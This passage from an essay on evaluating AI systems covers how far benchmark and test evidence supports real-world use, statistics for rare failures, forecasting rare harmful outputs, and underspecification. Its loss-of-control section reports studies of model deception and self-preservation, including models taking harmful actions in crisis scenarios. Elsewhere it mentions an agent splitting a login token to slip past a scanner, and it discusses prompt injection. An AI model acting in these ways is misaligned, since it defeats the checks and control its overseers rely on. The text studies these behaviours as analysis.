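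A step is easy to miss when the same word appears at both ends. The developer tested "legal tasks" and the firm performs "legal tasks", but the developer's questions came with the right documents and the firm's requests do not. Reynolds therefore asks evaluators to describe both ends of each step by the object tested, the cases covered, the operating conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. All five differ between the developer's test and the firm's work.

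No single organisation can supply all the evidence. The developer knows which version it tested and which questions it kept out of training, but only the firm can see its own requests and whether its lawyers catch the mistakes. The developer may also publish too little for the firm to use. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, adding irrelevant text to test questions typically changed a model's average score by less than one percentage point, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. A firm whose documents are full of irrelevant text would want to know which questions got worse, which the average score doesn't show.

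### Why two sound studies may not add up

Suppose the firm has good evidence for two neighbouring steps. It might seem safe to take them one after the other, but Reynolds argues that this does not follow. He writes the point as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

where Warr(C) means that there is enough evidence for the inference C, given its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing C₁ and then drawing C₂ from the result. He calls this the non-composition principle.

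The simplest way for a chain to fail is that one step does not connect to the next. The model could answer 90% of the supplied-document questions correctly, and lawyers could catch 99% of the invented citations in the product's drafts, while a fifth of the finished memos were still wrong. The product's search might miss a decisive case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers would not notice if they checked only the citations in the drafts. Neither study measured this error, because the developer's test involved no searching and the firm's study counted only invented citations.

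Similarly, some vendors advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved material from trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The vendors had inferred the whole product's accuracy from a property of one component, without published evidence for that inference. The percentages apply only to the versions tested, but later improvements would not justify the original inference.

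A chain can also fail when the studies do meet. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft and Z the state of the memo after a lawyer has checked it. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. One study might estimate P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts. A study of the lawyers would normally estimate P(Z | D), how often they fix a defective draft. But the formula needs P(Z | D, B), which may differ from one system to another.

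Suppose a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in every 100, mostly because it leaves out cases, and lawyers catch 6 of them. A low-scoring system produces 30, mostly with invented citations, and lawyers catch all 30. Across both systems, the lawyers catch 36 of the 40 defective drafts, or 90%. A firm that applied that rate to each system would expect lawyers to miss one defective draft per 100 from the high scorer and three from the low scorer. They actually miss four from the high scorer and none from the low scorer, so the firm would choose the wrong system.

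Caban estimates how much of a test's validity remains by multiplying. If the test loses 30% of its validity when its makers choose the tasks, 20% when they simulate users and 25% when they score the results, at most 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). He presents this as a heuristic, and it is a useful reminder that errors accumulate. In the legal example, though, multiplying the 90% by the 99% would give a precise-looking number that left out the missed cases.

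The firm can avoid much of the chain by testing the finished product on its own work. Reynolds imagines a trial with 200 requests about clauses that end an employment contract and 200 about how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The firm decides beforehand to accept the product for a type of request if fewer than 3% of memos still have serious defects after checking. In his invented results, 1 of the 200 checked memos on termination clauses is defective, compared with 18 of the 200 on notice periods. These results would justify using the product for termination clauses, with mandatory checking, but not for notice periods. They would not show that the benchmark predicts anything, because the firm tested only one product and could not see whether products with higher benchmark scores do better. The local trial replaces the benchmark for this decision but gives no direct evidence about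 the next version of the model.

Reynolds adds to Kane's work a procedure for checking whether the parts of an argument from scores to use connect. Kane had already required such an argument to be coherent and complete, and warned that strong evidence for one part cannot make up for weakness in another. Reynolds concedes that Kane's approach has room for every assumption Reynolds describes. But he argues that Kane presupposed that the parts connect, and that this needs checking when different organisations produce the studies separately.

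That defence is fair but modest. Nobody has yet shown that evaluators who follow the procedure make better decisions, and Reynolds himself calls for such a comparison. His procedure is also much better at finding mismatches between studies than at finding differences like those between the two systems' errors. An evaluator can find a mismatch by comparing the studies' written descriptions. But to suspect that lawyers will miss one system's errors more often, someone has to know what kinds of error each system makes and why lawyers overlook them. This is part of the knowledge of mechanism that testing was supposed to make unnecessary, although a firm could acquire it by examining failures rather than the model's internals.

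### How much of this evidence benchmarks provide

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well published benchmarks support the claims people make from them. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, how it did so and what its makers concluded.

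About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% drew their items only from data that happened to be available, and another 27% did so in part. Relying on such data can distort results in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, AIME is a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

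Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each. Benchmark makers should say exactly what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out, and should measure each component separately. They should test side skills on their own, so that a model doesn't lose marks for reasoning because it formatted its answer wrong. They should define the full range of possible tasks and sample from it, and explain the limitations of any items they reuse. Reuse makes it more likely that a model saw the answers in training.

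The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers published benchmarks, not the private tests that developers run before a release. A paper that omits evidence of validity may still describe a good test, but a customer can't tell that from the paper and would be wrong to treat the score as support for a broad claim.

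### Does a capability need a theory?

Disputes over definitions lead to a deeper disagreement about what evidence a claim such as "this model can reason" needs. Salaudeen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that evaluators start with the claim they want to make and then look for the kinds of validity it requires. For example, a claim about reasoning needs evidence that the questions measure reasoning, and a claim about use in hospitals needs evidence from hospitals.

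Freiesleben argued in 2026 that capability claims need more than this. As Reynolds summarises him, an argument from scores to a claim cannot by itself define a word like "reasoning". To define it, researchers need what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a theory of how the capability relates to tasks, internal processes and outside measures. A theory of reasoning might predict that success falls as a problem needs more steps, stays the same when the names in the problem change, and correlates with success at finding errors in proofs. Researchers could then test those predictions. Without them, two teams could both report high scores for "reasoning" and mean different things by the word.

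Researchers have already found some of the correlations such a theory would have to explain. Ilić and Gignac found that across 591 models and 12 tests, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. But Krakauer, in an analysis he calls preliminary, found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation across four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering appeared. This suggests a pattern found in one generation of models may not hold in the next. That supports Freiesleben's view that correlations need a theory behind them, but it also means researchers would have to keep retesting the theory.

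Reynolds thinks a decision about a particular use can go ahead without settling the matter. A theory that connected test scores with reasoning would still not show that lawyers catch a product's mistakes, and a firm that measures its own memos does not need to know whether the model reasons. He is right about the firm, which can sample the work it cares about. But nobody can yet sample the behavior of an agent with far more autonomy than any in use, so in situations like that no local trial can replace the theory. Adding more test questions of the same kind does not help much either, because the results may fit a broad capability and a narrow one equally well. This is a version of Goodman's riddle of induction. Freiesleben's demand is therefore hardest to avoid for claims about large future risks.

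### The evidence on loss of control

Uuk and colleagues applied these standards to one such risk, loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. They chose 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running). Three team members rated each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The team followed Salaudeen and colleagues in starting from claims, but added its own rules for combining the ratings.

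No study received the top rating for external validity. The reviewers judged the evidence for six properties, including deception and self-preservation, to be "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence points towards the property but has serious limitations. They called situational awareness "weakly implausible", and autonomous replication "speculative" because its two studies had conflicting results.

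In one self-preservation study, researchers put 16 models in crisis scenarios where a model could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. Some models did so. They may have been trying to survive, but they may also have been solving the problem they were given or playing the part the scenario suggested. Some reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own interests. The result is still a warning about how models can behave when given such a choice, but it is weak evidence that they generally tend to preserve themselves.

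The reviewers' way of combining ratings is open to criticism. They let a majority of good ratings decide the outcome for each study, so one study of situational awareness counted as strong evidence against the property even though its external validity was doubtful. By Kane's standard, good construct and content validity cannot make up for that. The reviewers softened their overall verdict on situational awareness because other studies disagreed. They found that more generous scoring would change that verdict from "weakly implausible" to "weakly plausible", and that stricter scoring would reduce most of the other properties to "speculative". Their evidence covers only models released up to mid-2025.

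Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of studies probably favoured striking results, which makes the weakness of the evidence more notable. Better tests could fix some faults, such as by defining each property more clearly and using questions that were not in the training data. External validity is harder to improve for the most dangerous properties. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model can copy itself across the open internet by letting it try, so the evidence may stay weak even if the ability is real. A regulator that waits for stronger evidence before acting might get it only from an actual incident.

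## How much do clean test results say about rare failures?

Suppose a developer solves the problem of external validity by drawing its tests at random from the requests that users will actually send, and the system passes every one. The developer still has only weak evidence about rare failures. A fault that appears once in a million uses will probably not appear in a few thousand tests, but in a product with 100 million uses a day, it will appear about once every 15 minutes on average.

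### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so if the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

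p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At 100 million uses a day, that bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number could also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish between the two. Whether 30,000 failures matter depends on their type, since a company might accept that many clumsy sentences but not deleted databases.

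The 95% describes how often the method works, so a developer who always calculates bounds this way will set them too low at most about one time in 20. With no failures, the 99% bound is 4.6/n. A single failure among the tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of use. Bringing it down to one failure a year would take as many tests as three years of use.

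### What the rule assumes

The bound is too low if the tests are not independent. Suppose the developer writes 100 scenarios and has a language model reword each one 100 times. If all the versions of a scenario pass or fail together, there are effectively only 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, or three million failures a day.

The tests must also come from the same distribution as real use. If long, unsupervised coding jobs make up 1% of use and none of the tests, the system could fail every one of them and still pass every test. That would be a million failures a day, over 30 times the supposed maximum. People trying to break the system make this worse, because they look for requests the developer did not think to test.

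Finally, the grader has to detect the failures. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never detects a certain kind, no number of clean tests provides evidence about that kind. A grader that examined one action at a time might well have passed the OpenAI agent that split up a login token to get it past a scanner.

### Aircraft, telephones and driverless cars

Engineers of safety-critical software ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a computer required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would fail on average about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.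 By the rule of three, showing the same reliability from tests with no failures would take about three times as long.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. The rates lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

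*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it prevents fewer failures. The paper cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long clean run after each repair. Language model developers have the same problem when they retrain a model to remove a failure, because the retrained model is a different system from the one they tested.

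They also derive a simple result about clean records. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the engineer starts with no view about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An engineer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours has to observe a billion first.

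The alternative is to start with good reasons for confidence, such as the success of the same team's earlier products. But if ten out of ten earlier products met the standard, the corresponding formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next one an 11/12 probability of meeting it, or about 92%, which is far below the confidence an aircraft needs. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. An AI developer whose last ten models behaved well would be in much the same position, particularly if the new model can do things that the old ones could not.

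Some complex software is very reliable. US telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this by running many switches in service, and the engineers could not have shown it by testing beforehand.

Computers have since become much cheaper. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that engineers can now simulate very long tests, so the doubt is now whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability engineers can demonstrate, since this depends on the system and the available evidence. Both points apply to language models. Developers can generate millions of test conversations, but other AI models often write the conversations and grade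 the results.

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because their failures are easy to recognise. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that it matched or beat human rates like this one. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

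| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate to within 20% of its true value, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% better than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

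The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The injury column shows that test driving works much better for failures that are fairly common. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the fatality rate by test driving before they released their cars.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven almost that far. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found a similar reduction of 81% in a separate study of 50 million miles.

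This is good evidence about injuries, but Waymo still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes alone. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* also describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo may bear no blame for this, but the table's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths at all.

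The cars also drove in a limited range of conditions. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and that the areas it covers get almost no snow. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall totals can understate unusual cases. Waymo gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers, so the evidence shows more about what a developer can learn after release than about what it could have known before.

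### What knowledge of structure adds

A bridge that has carried a 40-tonne lorry will carry a 20-tonne one, because the stress on its beams rises with the load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. It tends to fail when a particular combination of events occurs, which may be no more demanding than similar combinations that it handles correctly. Engineers can still be confident about untested inputs if they know how a system works.

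A 64-bit divider is a circuit that divides one whole number by another, each up to 64 binary digits long. Each number can take 2⁶⁴ values, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible pairs. A million machines, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need more than 10 million billion years to try them all.

But a simple divider does long division, which an engineer can check one step at a time. At each step, the circuit holds a remainder r smaller than the divisor d. It brings down the next binary digit, b, to form 2r + b. If the result is at least d, the circuit writes 1 in the answer and subtracts d. Otherwise, it writes 0. Since r is at most d − 1, the value 2r + b is at most 2d − 1, so the new remainder is again smaller than d. If every step follows this rule, the answer is right for every pair of numbers with a nonzero divisor.

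The subtraction is also easy to check. It uses a row of identical small circuits, each of which takes two binary digits and a borrow from its neighbour. Each circuit has only eight possible input combinations, so an engineer can test them all and then check the wiring between the circuits.

Intel's Pentium chip divided numbers using a table of stored values, and five entries were missing. Users discovered in 1994 that some divisions gave wrong answers, and replacing the chips cost Intel about $475 million. Intel estimated that the fault affected one in nine billion random divisions, so someone testing random numbers would have needed about 27 billion divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error. Checking each table entry against the rule that defined it would have found the fault. Intel later made more use of formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets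 its specification.

Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Still, a proof can cover every possible input, which no practical test of the divider could do.

Nobody can yet do this for a language model. It has many layers of similar design, but nobody can say what a particular layer should do for the whole model to behave well.

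### Why coverage worsens as tasks vary in more ways

A divider takes only two numbers, while a request to a language model can vary along many of the dimensions Burden describes, and each one multiplies the number of tests needed for the same coverage. A system that can combine its skills adds more dimensions, because users can ask it to do things like solve an equation and write the solution as a Latin poem.

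If the tests are a random sample of real use, the rule of three gives the same bound on the average failure rate after 10,000 clean tests whether requests vary along two dimensions or two hundred. The number of dimensions matters when a developer wants to know about particular combinations, or when use changes and previously rare combinations become common.

In the earlier example, a coding agent's situations differ in twelve respects, with ten settings for each. Suppose all the settings are equally common and independent. In 10,000 random tests, any particular pair of settings will come up about 100 times, so a fault that depends on two settings will almost certainly show. Any particular combination of four will come up about once. A fault that needs six particular settings has about a 1% chance of appearing in the tests, but at 100 million uses a day it would appear about 100 times a day.

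A developer who knew that failures never depended on more than three settings could therefore learn a great deal from 10,000 tests. But this is again knowledge of structure, which the tests cannot establish. A system that handles difficult cases may also still fail on easy ones. Burden asks what people should make of a chess system that can beat the world champion but loses to an amateur.

### Forecasting failures that have not appeared

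Unlike a faulty divider, a language model can give different replies to the same query, so a model that refuses a dangerous request today may have a small chance of answering it tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing.

A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. Researchers can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. For a specific harmful sentence, they can also calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. A test that records only whether a query produced the behaviour on one attempt discards this information.

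Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample, suggests how the riskiest queries should behave as the sample grows. For a query with elicitation probability q, Jones and colleagues define the score

ψ = −ln(−ln q),

which rises as q rises. They assume that among the riskiest queries, the share S(ψ) with a score above ψ follows

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

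where a is negative. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n will exceed, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Under this assumption, −ln q for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of about one in ten. A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

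Jones and colleagues tested the method on 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses were very large. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

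In a more realistic check, the team sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword that would make them useful to an attacker. The method correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of attempts 75% of the time. It also did well when the team varied the developer's standing instructions to the model and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. But a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does with real tools.

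These results help in deciding which risks need more attention, and using them is much better than assuming that a clean test means zero risk. But they are too imprecise to certify that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once a year. The largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many queries as the test, while a popular model receives billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to extend that far, but they could not check this.

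The method also assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies, or users who find new uses for it. OpenAI's simulated deployments partly address this problem for ordinary users. But at 100 million messages a day, a fault at their limit of about one in 200,000 messages would occur about 500 times a day.

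A fault with a separate trigger is harder still to predict. Suppose a certain company's name in a request causes a model to write insecure code, and no test query mentions the company. The ten riskiest test queries might produce insecure code for another reason, such as an ambiguous instruction, and the line through their scores would describe only failures of that kind. The Pentium fault was similar. Divisions that avoided the missing entries came out exactly right, so there were no growing errors to extrapolate from.

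Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could keep making forecasts after release, using real queries from users. These forecasts would rely less on guesses about future use and might give developers time to act before the first failure. Developers would still have to decide in advance which behaviours to measure.

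## Can two systems pass the same tests and behave differently elsewhere?

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show that the same observations can support conflicting predictions. Given a future date, such as 1 January 2036, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who generalises from "green" expects an emerald dug up in February 2036 to be green, while someone who generalises from "grue" expects it to be blue. Examining more emeralds before 2036 won't show which prediction is right, because each one will fit both.

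One objection is that grue is an artificial word whose definition includes a date. Goodman answered with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone observes them before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before 2036, and bleen otherwise", so for them green would be the word whose definition includes a date. Goodman thought people are right to prefer green, but only because predictions that used it have worked in the past.

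A model's training can leave the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose developers want to know whether an assistant obeys its user rather than instructions in a web page. In all 10,000 of their tests, the user pastes in the page and then says what to do, and the assistant obeys. It may have learned to obey the user or to obey the latest instruction. An agent like the one in OpenAI's speedrun gets its user's instructions first and opens the page later. In that case, a model that obeys the user would post to Slack, and one that obeys the latest instruction would post to GitHub. Passing all 10,000 tests puts an upper bound on the estimated failure rate only for requests that put the page first.

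Researchers have built many pairs of models that agree on the tests and disagree elsewhere. Such pairs are easy to build, unlike Block's conversation machine.

### A hundred copies of one model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the last layer, which gives the verdict, and in the order of the training examples. On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer for 93% of the pairs.

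A model can do well on those pairs by assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the sentence before it. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the worst copy got every answer wrong, the best got 66% right, and the average was 19%. The standard scores were almost no help in predicting which copies would do better on these pairs.

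Guessing would get 50% of these pairs right, so even the best copy had hardly mastered the grammar. All the copies also shared some faults. None got more than 4% right on a set of passive sentences, where the shortcut leads to the conclusion that "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". Testing any single copy on these sentences would have revealed that fault.

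*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that compared the copies' parameters. The copies that relied on the shortcut and those that did better lay in separate regions of parameter space, with higher loss in between, so they were not just noisy versions of the same solution. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the parameters fit the training data about equally well, and that which one a model ends up with depends on chance during training.

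D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in vision, medicine and language. Let R_P(f) be the average error of a model f on data from the training distribution P, and R_Q(f) its average error on some other distribution Q. Training is underspecified when it can produce many models with about the same R_P. A standard test measures only R_P, and

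R_P(f₁) ≈ R_P(f₂) does not imply R_Q(f₁) ≈ R_Q(f₂).

Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading training data. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks did help predict cancer in the training data, so we would expect every well-trained copy to use them and to fail in the same way when they are missing, whereas underspecified copies fail in different ways.

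To measure this, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They also took a larger model that others had already trained on far more images and fine-tuned it 30 times. The table shows the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | Smaller model | Larger model |
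|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

The larger model was much more accurate on the difficult images, but its copies still differed more on them than on standard photographs. On images with altered contrast, its copies differed more than the smaller model's did. A developer could not have used the standard scores to choose the copy that would be most accurate on the distorted images, because the two had little or no correlation.

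The team also trained ten copies of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed more from one another on photographs from a type of camera not used in their training. Two copies' confidence was almost equally reliable with the familiar cameras, but less similar in reliability with the new one. A clinic with that camera could not have learned of this difference from the usual test. Similar results for skin photographs were weaker, and chance could explain most of them.

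Greater size did not make BERT more consistent. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger version 1,000 times each. The estimated standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. All these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and few developers could afford to train a current one from scratch 100 times. It is therefore unclear whether copies of a current model would vary as much as BERT's.

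People who favour testing can fairly point out that tests revealed all of these differences. A clinic can try the retinal program on its own camera before using it. Underspecification is therefore as much a reason to vary the tests as a reason not to rely on them. However, someone has to realise that the camera might matter before they can test for it.

### Valid directions and a bad map

Some tests would not distinguish a good model from a useless one, even in familiar situations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, played until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full. A program that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in over 99% of positions. To find out whether a program keeps track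 of the board, testers have to look at sequences of moves, sometimes long ones.

They applied this idea to street directions by training transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on journeys through Manhattan. Each journey was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random routes. Both gave valid directions for nearly all new journeys, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

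If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, a model with an accurate map should allow the same onward turns after either. Such a model would score 1 on this test, but the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The team also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk model's directions, and it contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional slips could not explain this, because when the team added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

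The team then introduced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. They closed no streets, and the destination could always still be reached. When they replaced 1% of turns at random, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still gave valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns. Without detours, testers who checked only whether routes were valid would have rated the two models equal.

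Larger models of the time had a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved all of a set of simple puzzles about where three people were sitting. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could come next, and it scored only 0.21 on the equivalent of the junction test. That result is from 2024 and may not hold for current models.

The verdict on the random-walk model has since become less clear. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined its activations in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of junctions, they could tell from the activations at least nine times out of ten when the taxi was there. They also edited the activations to "move" the taxi to a different junction next to its destination. For 94% of the junctions they could test, the model made the correct turn from the new position more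 than half the time.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it loses its place on the map. It stores thousands of junctions in a limited space, so the signals for different junctions overlap. When the destination of a long journey is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and another junction's signal can take over. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that had produced the strange map. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

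The original criticism still fits the shortest-route model much better, because the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of its junctions. So both models gave nearly perfect directions, although the shortest-route model had a poor map and the random-walk model had a good one. Vafa and colleagues had misread the good map as a bad one because of how the random-walk model failed. The difference matters to a developer because the random-walk model needs practice at long journeys, while the shortest-route model needs to learn the streets.

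### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses around the sun. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts predict the planets' orbits, but Newton's law also applies to much besides planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits acquires knowledge like Kepler's or like Newton's.

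Researchers trained a model that predicted orbits accurately, even in simulated solar systems that were not in its training data. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of correct gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. They reasoned that how a model generalises from a few examples reveals its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule it tends to favour, so a model that had already found Newton's law should need few examples. But its predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted these predictions, the program found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each slice of the data.

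In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier team had presented the data. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model began training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, then varied how many past positions the model could use.

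Newton's law needs only two. If r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and Δt is a short interval, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²,

where G is the gravitational constant and M the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model limited to two positions developed activations that matched the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match). A model that could use 100 positions matched the dimensions of the ellipse instead, with an R² of about 0.998. Each model matched the other's quantities less well, at about 0.9, so the contrast is one of degree.

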